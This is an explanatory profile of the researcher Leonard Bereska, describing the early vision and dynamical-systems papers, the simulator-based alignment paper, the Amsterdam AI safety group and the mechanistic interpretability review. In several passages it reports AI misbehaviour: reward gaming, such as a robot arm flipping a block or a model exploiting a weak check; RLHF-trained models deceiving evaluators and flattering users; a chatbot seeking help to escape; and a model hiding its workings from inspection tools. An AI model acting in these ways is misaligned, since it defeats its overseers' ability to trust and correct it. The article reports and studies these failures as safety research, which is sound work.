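# Leonard Bereska: career and research in AI alignment and mechanistic interpretability

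## Education, early machine learning research and the Amsterdam doctorate

Leonard Bereska is a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who works on AI alignment and mechanistic interpretability. Bereska trained as a physicist, published first on computer vision and then on dynamical systems, and turned to AI safety during a doctorate that began in October 2021. Bereska's best-known work on AI safety is *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), which surveys the interpretability field's concepts, methods and relevance to safety. Bereska also published a position paper on language models in 2023 and a paper on a method for measuring superposition in 2025. The index ML Anthology lists Bereska as the first of four authors on the 2025 paper.

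### Basic concepts

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. This is hard partly because engineers train modern systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They adjust the numbers in a neural network, a large mathematical function, until its outputs score well on examples, but a good score does not show how the network computes those outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by reverse engineering the network's internal computations into algorithms and concepts people can understand. If this worked well enough, they could look for unwanted goals inside a system instead of waiting for them to show in its behaviour.

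A neuron is one unit of a network layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A layer of 1,000 neurons turns each input into 1,000 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in that space.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, which makes them harder to interpret than neurons that each stand for one feature. A neuron might be active both for legal prose and for the names of fish, and a researcher could not tell from its activation alone which of the two was present.

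One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features overlap, though they then interfere with each other. Two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but three features can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, at strength 1, a reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5 instead of 0, which does little harm if the network discards negative readings. When two are present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement is useful only for features that rarely occur together.

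Researchers commonly undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network they train to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons, in the hope that each entry will match a single feature.

### Physics at Heidelberg and a paper on images

Bereska completed a bachelor's degree in physics at the University of Heidelberg in September 2016 and a master's there in February 2019, according to the PDF version of Bereska's CV. The final grade for the master's was 1.0, the best on the German scale. The web version of the CV also lists a year of study in Taipei (2014–15) and describes the master's as computational physics, with subjects including machine learning, computer vision and time series analysis. From August to October 2017, Bereska was a research intern at the Central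 Institute of Mental Health in Mannheim, working on how to initialise a piecewise-linear recurrent neural network.

The master's thesis, *Unsupervised Disentanglement of Geometric Shape and Visual Appearance*, shares its subject with Bereska's first publication, *Unsupervised Part-Based Disentangling of Object Shape and Appearance* (Lorenz, Bereska and colleagues, 2019). The paper appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Bereska was the second of four authors, all in Heidelberg's image processing group. According to the university's record, the paper was a best-paper finalist, among the top 45 of 5,160 submissions.

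A photograph mixes an object's shape (such as its pose) with its appearance (its colour and texture). Lorenz and colleagues wanted a network that separates the two, so that one could change either on its own. Earlier methods relied on images with labelled poses, which exist for human bodies and faces but for few other things. Without labels, shape and appearance are difficult to separate because moving an arm, for example, also changes the colour of the pixels it newly covers.

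Their network describes an object as a set of parts, typically ten to twenty, and gives each part a map of its location and a list of numbers describing its appearance. Training starts from an image and two altered copies, one with changed brightness, contrast and hue, and one with a warped shape. The network has to take shape from the recoloured copy and appearance from the warped one, then combine them to rebuild the original. It can do this well only if colour doesn't affect its description of shape and pose doesn't affect its description of appearance. A further term in the training objective makes the part maps move with the warp. Lorenz and colleagues applied that term to each map's centre and spread because a pixel-by-pixel version was unstable and tended to produce useless maps that were uniform across the image.

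To test how well the method captured shape, they measured how accurately a single linear layer could predict human-marked landmarks from the part positions. On a dataset of human activity, the error was 2.79% of the image's edge length, compared with 4.91% for the best earlier method without labels and 2.16% for one with labels. On cat faces, the error was 9.88% of the distance between the eyes, down from 15.35%. On celebrity faces, however, an earlier method did slightly better, with an error of 3.19% compared with 3.24%.

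They then swapped shape and appearance between fashion photographs and compared the results with those of a method that used pose labels. Their approach preserved identity slightly better but pose less precisely. At the strictest threshold, it placed 85.6% of body keypoints correctly, against 95.2% for the labelled method. The pose comparison favours the labelled method, which had trained on keypoints from the same estimator used for scoring.

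The problem somewhat resembles that of superposition, because several causes share one signal in both, without labels to tell them apart.

### Networks as models of dynamical systems

From February 2019 to September 2021, Bereska was a research assistant at Heidelberg, working on dendritic computation and dynamical systems. The resulting paper, *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Brenner, Hess and colleagues, 2022), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It lists Bereska's affiliations as Amsterdam and the Mannheim institute that hosted the 2017 internship.

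The published version lists Bereska fourth of seven authors, and its note on equal contribution covers Manuel Brenner and Florian Hess. *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Identifying Unkown Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2021), a version submitted to another conference a few months earlier, lists Brenner first and Bereska second, with an asterisk beside both names. Bereska's PDF CV cites the 2022 paper as Brenner, Bereska "et al.", which matches the older order.

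A dynamical system is a rule for how a state changes over time. Scientists often have measurements of a system, such as a brain or the weather, without knowing the rule. Brenner and colleagues fitted a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal state at every time step, to such measurements to approximate the unknown rule. Forecast accuracy is a poor test of the network when the system is chaotic, because two almost identical starting points soon drift apart and even an excellent model's forecasts become inaccurate. The researchers therefore let the trained network run freely and compared the overall geometry and rhythm of its trajectories with those of the real system.

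Their starting point was the piecewise-linear network. Leaving out external inputs and noise, its state z evolves as

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W φ(zₜ₋₁) + h

where A gives each unit its own time scale, W holds the connections between units, h is a constant, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Because φ consists of two straight pieces, the model is exactly linear within each region of its state space, and one can solve for its fixed points (states that do not change) and its cycles instead of hunting for them by simulation. For a network fitted to the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos in three variables, Brenner and colleagues located all fixed points in under a second and cycles of up to the fortieth order within 20 seconds, on a single processor.

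The drawback is that such networks tend to need many dimensions. The remedy imitates dendrites, the branches through which biological neurons receive signals and which do some processing of their own. Each unit gets k thresholds where it used to have one:

φ(z) = α₁ max(0, z − h₁) + … + αₖ max(0, z − hₖ)

Training sets the slopes α and the thresholds h. The function is still piecewise linear, so the exact methods still apply. Brenner and colleagues also proved that any dendritic network with M units and k branches is equivalent to an ordinary piecewise-linear network with M × k units, so the dendritic form is more compact.

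They compared the dendritic network with four other methods on four simulated systems and on recordings of human brain and heart activity. It came first or second in most comparisons. On a model of a bursting neuron, its mismatch in geometry was 0.61 (lower is better), against 2.83 for the next-best method. SINDy, which builds equations from a library of polynomial terms, did better on Lorenz-63, with 0.04 against 0.13. But the equations of Lorenz-63 are polynomials, so SINDy started with the right form. It failed altogether on both human recordings and on a simulated population of neurons. The dendritic network's clearest gain was in size. It modelled Lorenz-63 with 22 variables, while another method with about as many adjustable parameters used 345.

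Interpretability was a stated aim of this work, but in a different sense from that in Bereska's later papers. Brenner and colleagues built a model simple enough to analyse from the outset, whereas mechanistic interpretability mostly involves finding structure in networks after they have been trained for performance.

### The doctorate in Amsterdam

Bereska joined the University of Amsterdam's Video & Image Sense (VIS) Lab as a doctoral student in October 2021, according to the lab's news page. Bereska's supervisor, Efstratios (Stratis) Gavves, works on computer vision, particularly time in video, and won two grants for that subject in 2020. One was a Dutch Vidi grant, which the university summarised as "finding time in videos" (University of Amsterdam, *Efstratios Gavves receives NWO Vidi grant*, 2020). The other was a European Research Council Starting Grant worth about €1.5 million over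 five years (University of Amsterdam, *Efstratios Gavves receives European research grant*, 2020).

The European grant funds Project EVA, which, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, proposes to develop algorithms that anticipate what will happen next in a video, such as where a tumour will be in five seconds given a patient's breathing. Bereska's work soon moved far from video prediction, but Bereska and Gavves (2023) still credit the EVA grant in *Taming Simulators*, a paper about aligning language models.

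Bereska's thesis is titled *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, and the PDF CV gives 2025 as the expected year of graduation. It is unclear whether Bereska has defended the thesis. Bereska is not on the 2025 thesis list of the University of Amsterdam's Informatics Institute or on the university's 2026 list, whose newest entry dates from 23 April. Bereska was also not among the three new doctors the VIS Lab congratulated in October 2026, though a defence at some other point after April remains possible. Bereska's latest recorded role is PhD candidate, since October 2021, and Bereska's undated website gives the same title.

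The first paper to come wholly out of the doctorate, *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems with Competitive Federated Reservoir Computing* (Bereska and Gavves, 2022), continued the work on dynamical systems. Bereska was the first author and Gavves the only co-author. The paper appeared at the Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents (CoLLAs) in Montréal in August 2022.

The dynamics of real systems change, sometimes abruptly, but most methods for learning them assume they stay fixed. A network that keeps training after a change tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Bereska and Gavves wanted a model that adapts to each new regime and remembers the old ones, without storing past data or being told when the regime changes.

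They used reservoir computing, in which the connections of a recurrent network are random and stay fixed. Training touches only a linear output layer, or head, that reads a prediction off the network's state. If H holds the states and X the values to predict, the best head has a closed formula:

W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ HᵀX

where λ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. The random part cannot forget, since it never learns. The products HᵀH and HᵀX are sums over data points, so the model can add each new batch to a running total and throw the raw data away. The federated reservoir computing of the title is this trick, which other researchers had devised for data scattered across many computers. Bereska and Gavves applied it to data scattered across time.

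A single head would still be a compromise between regimes, so they gave the reservoir ten heads and, for each sequence, updated only the one with the lowest prediction error. If the error of the most recently used head more than doubles, the algorithm treats the system as changed and assigns a new head. The exact threshold matters little, because a real change typically raised the error tenfold or more.

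For the experiments they took three standard systems, gave each four different parameter settings, and trained on the four settings in turn. No existing method fitted the task, so they built two baselines from an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network. One adds elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The other replays stored data from earlier settings, which breaks their own rule against keeping raw data. Errors on the first setting, after training on all four, show how much each model had forgotten:

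| System | LSTM with weight consolidation | LSTM with replay | Reservoir with competing heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 10.1 | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| Lorenz-63 | 463 | 19.4 | 7.7 |
| Lorenz-96 (a weather model) | 162 | 1.78 | 2.93 |

*Mean squared error of one-step-ahead predictions, in thousandths; lower is better.*

Since Bereska and Gavves scaled the data to unit variance, an error of 0.463 is nearly half the total variation. The competing heads avoid that kind of collapse without stored data, but they do not outperform replay in general.

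The competing heads also inherit the reservoir's weakness as a predictor. Their error on the third Lorenz-96 setting was 197, but forgetting explains little of this, since a reservoir trained on that setting alone scored 189. An LSTM trained on it alone scored 20.4. Small differences in these results deserve some caution, because on the Van der Pol oscillator the competing heads did better than the single-setting reservoir (1.3 against 4.5 on the first setting), even though Bereska and Gavves treat the single-setting reservoir as an upper limit on performance. The reservoir predicts less accurately than the LSTM but is faster. Its experiments took a couple of minutes on an Apple M1, while the LSTM training took a couple of hours.

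The paper ends with a short ethics statement. Bereska and Gavves call a brain-like memory that keeps learning "a crucial step towards general artificial intelligence", and write that general AI could have enormous benefits but "also poses an existential risk to humanity". They foresaw no direct harm from their research. This is slightly odd, since by their own description they were working towards the technology they considered a risk. Bereska's publications from 2023 onwards address that risk.

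## The move to AI safety: the 2023 simulators paper and AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam

Bereska moved to AI safety between August 2022, when the reservoir computing paper appeared, and the spring of 2023. The earliest dated evidence is *AI Alignment* (2023), a talk Bereska gave to VIS Lab colleagues on 28 March. Bereska and Gavves were reading alignment essays for *Taming Simulators* in mid-May, according to the access dates in its bibliography. Bereska presented the paper in Singapore on 17 July, according to the date on Bereska and Gavves's slides. In August, Bereska completed an online course on machine learning safety, which Bereska's *cv* page lists with a certificate.

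The student projects listed on Bereska's *academic* page changed at about the same time. Of the seven master's projects that began before July 2023, six apply machine learning to medical images and none concerns safety. Of the twelve that began later, nine are about the inner workings of neural networks or the behaviour of language models.

Bereska later explained the move to Folia, the university's newspaper. According to Stoop (2024), in *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary*, the rapid progress of language models such as ChatGPT was a "wake-up call" for Bereska and several other doctoral students. The worry about existential risk predated ChatGPT, but it was only a closing remark in the 2022 paper and had become the subject of the work by the following spring.

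The March talk was partly an attempt to persuade colleagues to care about alignment. Bereska's first reason was that a public scare about AI might threaten their jobs and alignment research might be a way out, and the second was existential risk. Bereska then explained two ways training can go wrong. In one, the reward is badly specified. Researchers who wanted a robot arm to stack LEGO blocks rewarded it for raising the red block, and it could earn the reward by flipping the block over. In the other, the reward is fine but the system learns the wrong goal from it. An agent that should have visited a series of spheres in a set order learned to follow another ball instead, which worked in training but failed in testing.

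Bereska connected this second failure to continual learning, the subject of the 2022 paper. A network that forgets becomes incompetent when its surroundings change, but the agent chasing the wrong ball was still competent. This is more worrying because a competent system with a wrong goal can do more damage than one that has stopped working.

### The argument of *Taming Simulators*

Older arguments about dangerous AI mostly concern agents, systems that choose actions to pursue goals. A language model that has completed only its first stage of training does not obviously fit these arguments, because its developers have trained it only to predict the next word of a text. Bereska and Gavves asked how dangerous goals could arise from such a model. They use the term "GPT" only for models of this kind, and in a footnote they exclude GPT-4 because OpenAI trained it further for other objectives.

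They start from the simulator hypothesis, which holds that a text predictor will simulate the causal processes behind the text "if optimized sufficiently strongly". What a person says next depends on what they believe and want, so a model may need to reproduce some of that person's thinking to predict their reply very well. By the same reasoning, a model trained on descriptions of the physical world may learn to simulate physical processes. Bereska (2023) later supported this idea in a talk by citing an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a network only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board.

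The model is then a simulator, and each character or thing it simulates is a simulacrum. If a user asks the model to describe a tranquil forest, the simulacrum is the forest, which has no goals. If the user asks for a persuasive speech on recycling, the simulacrum is a speaker urging an audience to act. Bereska and Gavves class the speaker as agentic, but say that the model itself has no intentions and that the speaker only mimics goal-directed behaviour.

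A simulator need not favour the goals of its characters. A model continuing an adventure story will bring in enemies, even though they are bad for the hero, because it predicts what such stories usually contain. The prediction orthogonality hypothesis holds more generally that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill in pursuing them, so its characters may be harmful even when its training objective is harmless.

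Bereska and Gavves see two ways this could cause real danger. One is that a simulated agent becomes capable enough to be dangerous, although it exists only inside the simulation. They say numerous examples show that it could break out, but they describe only one. In 2022 a chatbot convinced a Google engineer that it was sentient and asked for help to get out. The chatbot did not get out, and the case is decent evidence that a simulated character can sway a person but weak evidence that it can carry out a plan of its own.

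Bereska and Gavves also discuss simulated villains under the heading of mesa-optimisation, in which training produces an internal process that pursues an objective different from the training objective. The two are better kept separate, because a good predictor should produce a villain when the story calls for one. If the model as a whole came to pursue a different objective, it would no longer be the pure predictor that the simulator hypothesis describes, and choosing better characters would not help.

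Developers can also turn the simulator into an agent on purpose, through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgements of the model's answers. The user then deals with an agent built on top of the simulator instead of the simulator itself, and Bereska and Gavves think this could raise the risk of catastrophe. They associate RLHF with power-seeking and with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They also cite the "Waluigi effect", a conjecture that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to draw out a character with the opposite one.

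They conclude that RLHF is not a reliable alignment method because it "directly optimizes to deceive human evaluators". They take this from a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. This reason is overstated. RLHF optimises for approval, and deception earns more approval only where evaluators cannot tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. But this weaker claim is enough to support their conclusion, since evaluators will miss more as tasks get harder. The conclusion also marks a change of emphasis. Bereska's slides from March, two months before the paper's sources were collected, had listed RLHF among the remedies for badly specified rewards.

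The paper then describes what success might look like in its "cyborg" vision, where an aligned simulator becomes part of the user's extended self. Bereska and Gavves compare the simulator to the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which they say predicts the world to serve older and simpler drives. A language model would add another predictive layer, with the goals still coming from the human. They wonder whether ChatGPT might be a first step towards this, which is hard to reconcile with their view that RLHF puts a separate and possibly misaligned agent between the human and the simulator.

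The other vision is emulation. Copying a whole brain in software may have to wait for superintelligent AI, but language models already imitate parts of human thinking. Researchers might build on them to emulate functions such as moral reasoning without copying the biology. Bereska and Gavves say this would require advances in interpretability, the field in which Bereska has mostly worked since. They also accept that such emulations would be superhuman and might outcompete people, which they see as a transition to "a potentially worthy successor" rather than a loss of control. Many people who worry about AI risk would reject that view, because humans who are outcompeted have lost control even if they approve of their successor.

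Most of the framework comes from essays on LessWrong, an online forum where much early alignment research appeared. The pseudonymous writer janus set out the simulator view in *Simulators* (2022), and Bereska and Gavves credit both hypotheses to janus in the Singapore slides. Their use of the term simulacra also comes from janus. The cyborg vision and all three of the paper's diagrams come from *Cyborgism* (2023), by NicholasKees and janus. Bereska and Gavves's own contribution was to assemble these ideas into an argument about alignment and present it to an academic audience, at a symposium session on human–AI collaboration. They also promise research directions in the abstract, but the paper offers little beyond the need for better interpretability.

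### How well the argument holds up

Bereska and Gavves do not say how much optimisation counts as "optimized sufficiently strongly", so if a model predicted well without simulating anything, a defender could always answer that it needed more training. A model might also predict well by using shortcuts, just as someone who had read thousands of weather reports could guess that "scattered" often comes before "showers" without knowing anything about the atmosphere. Such shortcuts stop helping at some point, but a network of limited size may do better by collecting more of them than by simulating the weather. Text may also not contain enough information to identify its causes.

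Bereska had met a similar problem in the work on dynamical systems, but there the researchers could check the network against simulated systems whose equations they knew, and nobody has such equations for human conversation. The Othello result is useful because the correct board position is known, but it shows only that a network can represent a small, fully specified world. The hypothesis is more plausible as a claim about a tendency than as a claim that a good predictor contains working copies of human minds.

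*Taming Simulators* locates the danger mainly in the characters and in later fine-tuning, but *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, another forum essay, describes versions of both failures from Bereska's March talk in models trained to predict text. First, the most probable continuation of a text is often not the true or useful one, so prediction is itself a slightly wrong objective, and even a perfect simulator could be misaligned. Second, a network that predicts well in training might do so for reasons that no longer hold once people use it. The essay is still fairly hopeful, suggesting that such models may be safer than ordinary optimisers and that a very capable one could help with alignment by simulating a superhuman alignment researcher.

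*Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, a 2025 comparison written for the training programme AI Safety Camp, rates the potential for misalignment as high in agents and mild to moderate in simulators, while tools shift the dangers elsewhere. These ratings are conceptual judgements rather than measurements, but they support Bereska and Gavves's concern about turning simulators into agents. The paper also notes that real systems may blend the three types, which makes the ratings harder to apply.

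That caveat matters today because developers now follow text-prediction training with far more reinforcement learning than in 2023, much of it on programming and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. By the paper's own footnote, the leading assistants are not GPTs. The warning about making agents from simulators therefore fits current models better than the description of language models as simulators. The specific concern about deceiving human evaluators applies less when a computer checks the answers, although a model can still exploit a badly written check, much as the robot arm could flip its block. The simulator view may still help to explain how an assistant slips into another character, since the assistant keeps much of what it learned from prediction. Bereska's undated personal website still lists simulacra in language models as a research interest.

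### AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam

In September 2023 Bereska co-founded the AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam (AISA), a group for students and researchers at the university. In a talk on 7 November 2023 to the Benelux branch of ELLIS, a European network for AI research, Bereska said the group wanted to make the Netherlands, and Amsterdam in particular, a centre for AI safety at a time when attention was on London and the United States.

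The group began with a talk and question session with OpenAI staff on AI and existential risk, and Bereska managed the event on the Amsterdam side. In October it held a panel discussion, "AI Risks: From Today to Doomsday", with Cotra as keynote speaker. Most of the panellists were not safety specialists, according to their introductions (Amsterdam AI Safety Initiative, 2023). Eric Nalisnick and Jakub Tomczak worked on probabilistic and generative models, Iris Groen worked on human vision, and Tim Bakker, a doctoral student, had recently spoken in public about existential risk. The organisers asked them which risks worried them most, from bias to AI takeover, and which parts of the problem had no technical solution. Reading groups followed from January to March 2024.

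Stoop reported that by its first anniversary AISA had grown from a handful of researchers to about 60 students and doctoral candidates. Bereska had expected researchers to join and was surprised that students were the most concerned. Teaching contributed to the growth. The university's AI courses had not covered AI safety, so Bereska personally asked lecturers to make room for it and found them more open than expected. In a master's course on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks), Bereska taught mechanistic interpretability as part of a section on safety, with Bakker and Leon Lang covering other topics.

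AISA also runs a small research group in which master's students work on mechanistic interpretability. The topics of Bereska's student projects in 2024 included how language models represent truth, sparse autoencoders in a network that plays Othello, and the inner workings of networks that resist adversarial attack. The last topic is also a theme of Bereska's 2025 paper.

Bereska's present role in AI Safety Amsterdam is uncertain. The June 2026 version of its *About us* page still lists Bereska as the research group's supervisor, but its home page already listed Leon Eshuijs as supervisor in April. Eshuijs is also the only supervisor listed on its *Research Hub*. Andreea Ioana Chivu is now the organisation's director, and Julia Belloni and Ana Paula Castillo are co-directors.

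AISA may also have become part of Safe AI Netherlands, which describes itself in *Over ons* ("About us") as a national foundation formed in 2026, with chapters in Groningen, Amsterdam and Utrecht. Castillo directs the Amsterdam chapter, and an Andreea is among the co-founders, but the foundation traces its history to a student group in Groningen and does not mention AISA.

### Views on risk and timelines

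In the March 2023 talk, Bereska told colleagues that people would likely develop AI more powerful than humans in the foreseeable future, that it would not be beneficial by default, and that the current path could end in catastrophe. The wording is weaker in the July slides from Singapore, where such AI "may" arrive and "may not" be beneficial. Bereska returned to the March wording in November, so the July version probably reflects a more cautious paper or a different audience rather than a change of mind.

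The March and November slides cite other people's forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2059 for AGI. The median on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had moved from 2064 to 2032 in three years. For transformative AI, which the slides define by a tenfold increase in the growth rate, Cotra's median had moved from 2050 to 2040. Bereska himself concluded only that both were likely "within our lifetime" and that uncertainty was high.

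By September 2024 Bereska's view was more specific. Bereska told Stoop that systems such as AGI could cause "devastating and irreversible damage" and that it was "not unlikely" they would be here by 2027. Bereska worried that there might not be enough time to manage the risks, but thought people could avoid the worst if they acted as quickly as they had in the COVID pandemic. Bereska also saw risks in safety research itself, because researchers need to study advanced models that can mislead people, and compared this dilemma to that of virologists who make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

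"Not unlikely" is a vague forecast that could reasonably mean anything from perhaps 20% to more than half. The forecast date was far earlier than most of the dates Bereska had shown in 2023. Safe AI Netherlands, on a page from December 2026, gives no year. It says that AI may soon do most economically and strategically important thinking, including AI research, if development continues on its present course, but that nobody can give an exact timeline.

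## The 2024 review of mechanistic interpretability

Bereska and Gavves released *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* in April 2024, revised it in August and published it that year in Transactions on Machine Learning Research. They call it the first comprehensive exploration of the field, though two shorter reviews came out at about the same time. Until then, the most accessible introductions had been blog posts and lists. The acknowledgements use the first person singular, which suggests that Bereska did most of the writing.

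### What counts as mechanistic

Bereska and Gavves distinguish four ways of interpreting a model. Suppose a language model completes a sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". Behavioural methods treat the model as a black box, so a researcher would vary the sentence and record how the answer changed. Attributional methods estimate how much each part of the input, such as the word "Colosseum", contributed to the answer. Concept-based methods start from an idea the researcher already has, such as honesty, and look for a matching pattern in the model's activations. Mechanistic interpretability works upwards from the network's components to find the computation that leads from the input to "Rome". Its ultimate aim is a complete description of the network, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode.

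They say that this ambition, together with a strong motivation from AI safety, sets the field apart. That makes it hard to decide whether a given experiment belongs to the field, and they accept that the line is blurred for some methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a much longer survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), has a test that is easier to apply. It counts work as mechanistic if the work deals with a model's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect. By this test, researchers can do mechanistic interpretability without hoping to reverse engineer a whole network.

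### Features, circuits and universality

The review's main definition of a feature is a fundamental unit of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. It need not mean anything to a person, since a network may rely on patterns that people do not perceive. For the precise version, Bereska and Gavves follow work by Engels and colleagues. A candidate feature is reducible if some transformation splits it into parts a and b whose joint distribution has one of these forms:

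p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

p(a, b) = w p₁(a, b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b)

If the first equation holds, the parts are statistically independent and the candidate is two features. If the second holds and p₁ has fewer dimensions, the candidate is a mixture of patterns that occur on different occasions.

This definition does not fully agree with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features are directions in activation space. Engels and colleagues found that language models place the days of the week around a circle and use it for problems such as working out what day comes two days after Saturday. A circle needs two coordinates, which are not independent because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. The circle therefore counts as one feature, although no single direction can represent it. Bereska and Gavves accept this as a convincing counterexample to the strict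 hypothesis but keep the hypothesis as a useful simplification.

The network trained on Othello shows why researchers shouldn't give up on linearity too quickly. At first, they could decode the board state from the network only with a non-linear method, because they labeled the pieces as black or white. Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, found that a linear method worked when he labeled them as the player's own or the opponent's.

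Bereska and Gavves give a second definition, in which features are whatever a network would assign to individual neurons if it had enough of them. The definition follows naturally from the idea of superposition, but it refers to a larger network that nobody has trained, so it is difficult to check.

Features and the weights that connect them form circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. One well-known circuit continues repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, the circuit helps the model predict "Lovelace" after a later "Ada". Bereska and Gavves call a feature or circuit that recurs across models and tasks a motif.

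Motifs suggest that different networks may learn the same things. Bereska and Gavves divide this idea into two hypotheses. Strong universality means that the same core features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways on similar tasks and data. Weak universality means that networks converge on analogous solutions, but the features and circuits that implement them vary with details such as the random seed. If strong universality held, researchers could largely reuse a catalogue of circuits from one model when studying the next. Otherwise, they would have to redo much of the detailed work for every new model. The evidence in the review supports weak universality but not strong universality. In small networks trained on group composition, a generalised form of arithmetic, families of circuits recurred, but the precise circuits seemed somewhat arbitrary.

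### Observing and intervening

The review classifies methods partly by whether researchers only observe a network or also change it. Sparse autoencoders are observational, and so is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict some property from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. A powerful probe may also compute the property itself, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

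To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene, most often by activation patching. Suppose they want to know where a language model retrieves the city in which a landmark stands. They choose two prompts that differ only in the landmark. The model completes the clean prompt, about the Colosseum, with "Rome", and the corrupted prompt, about the Eiffel Tower, with "Paris". They then proceed as follows:

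1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Eiffel Tower prompt and record the answer, "Paris".
3. Run it on the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one chosen place, such as the output of one layer, with the activation saved from the Colosseum run.
4. Compare the answers. If "Paris" has changed to "Rome", the chosen place carries information that decides the city.

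The change is often partial. For example, suppose the model scores "Rome" 4 points above "Paris" on the clean prompt and 4 points below it on the corrupted one. A patch that puts "Rome" 2 points ahead has recovered 6 of the 8 points, or 75%.

Both prompts have the same grammar, so the parts of the model that handle grammar should do much the same in both runs, and patching them should change little. Researchers could instead set an activation to zero, but this may put the network in a state it never normally enters, and the answer could then change for reasons unrelated to cities.

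Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. Clean-to-corrupted patching finds components that are sufficient to restore the answer, while corrupted-to-clean patching finds components that are necessary for it. If either of two components is enough to produce "Rome", restoring one brings the answer back, but damaging one changes nothing because the other still produces it. If the model needs both, restoring one doesn't bring the answer back, but damaging either loses it. The main text of the review describes the two directions correctly, but a figure caption swaps them. Networks can also reorganise to make up for a missing component, which researchers call the hydra effect, so a component may matter in normal use even though removing it does no visible harm.

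Patching shows where a computation happens but reveals less about how it works. Researchers can test a full explanation with causal scrubbing. They replace activations with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, then check whether the model performs as before.

At the time of the review, researchers had produced fairly complete accounts of small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition. In larger language models, they had explained only narrow behaviours, such as how GPT-2 identifies which of two people in a sentence received something.

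### The safety argument

The review's technical parts mostly report experiments. The safety argument is largely about what interpretability could do, and many of its sources are essays on alignment forums.

Bereska and Gavves expect mechanistic interpretability to help at every stage of training. Developers could design networks that are easier to read, look for early signs of misalignment during training, and screen the finished model for deception. They also hope researchers can predict new abilities before they fully appear, and remove private or dangerous information from a model. Direct evidence of an unintended goal inside a model might persuade developers to take more care.

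Some of their other hopes would need far more understanding. These include an AI system with provable guarantees about its behaviour and "microscope AI", where people extract a model's knowledge of the world without letting the model act. Researchers might even find a model's internal representation of human values and redirect its internal search process towards it. Bereska and Gavves also return to the theme of *Taming Simulators* and suggest looking inside text predictors for simulated agents, or for the search processes such agents would depend on.

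The review understates the importance of how much understanding each benefit requires. Finding one deceptive process is useful even if researchers don't understand the rest of the network, but to show that a model has none, they would need to account for nearly everything it computes.

Bereska and Gavves concede that interpretability may do little about broader risks, such as harmful economic structures that emerge from many AI systems together, and that it could make matters worse by speeding up AI progress. Their examples of such progress include network designs inspired by the circuit for repeated patterns, and scaling laws. The first example is fair, but the second is odd because researchers found scaling laws mainly by comparing training runs rather than by looking inside models. A technique for deleting dangerous knowledge could also be used for censorship, and tools that reveal a model's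 weaknesses could help attackers as well as defenders. A wrong explanation could also lead people to trust a system too much.

### Obstacles and recommendations

The most obvious obstacle is scale, because tracing a circuit by hand soon becomes infeasible as models get larger. Bereska and Gavves therefore want to automate it. Existing explanations are also incomplete, and researchers tend to show their best examples from small models. Even a full view of a network might not help if the network uses concepts that people do not have. In the worst case, a capable model could learn to hide its workings from the tools people use to inspect it.

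They make four main recommendations:

- clarify the field's concepts and use established terms where they exist;
- set standards for testing explanations, including networks whose circuits are known in advance;
- scale the methods up, largely through automation;
- extend the work to vision models, reinforcement learning and the training process itself.

The review's recommendation on scale is hard to reconcile with its caution about capabilities. It asks interpretability researchers to avoid advancing AI capabilities, and it cites a concern that automated interpretability could help AI systems improve themselves rapidly. It recommends caution without saying when the danger would outweigh the benefit.

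Bereska and Gavves described the leading systems of 2024 as trained mainly for prediction and relatively safe, and thought that interpreting reinforcement learning could prove critical for the next generation. Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning much more, which makes the advice to study it more relevant. The field still largely lacks the standards that Bereska and Gavves called for. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues ranked evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as its most pressing open problems.

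### Reception

Barez and colleagues name the review first among the surveys they build on, and describe it as covering interpretability methods with a focus on safety. They also write that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but that this is "largely untested". This criticism partly applies to the review. Bereska and Gavves hedge most of the benefits they expect and warn about misplaced trust, but they also state, without much support, that deeper understanding allows more reliable control, and they rarely ask whether a simpler method would achieve the same thing.

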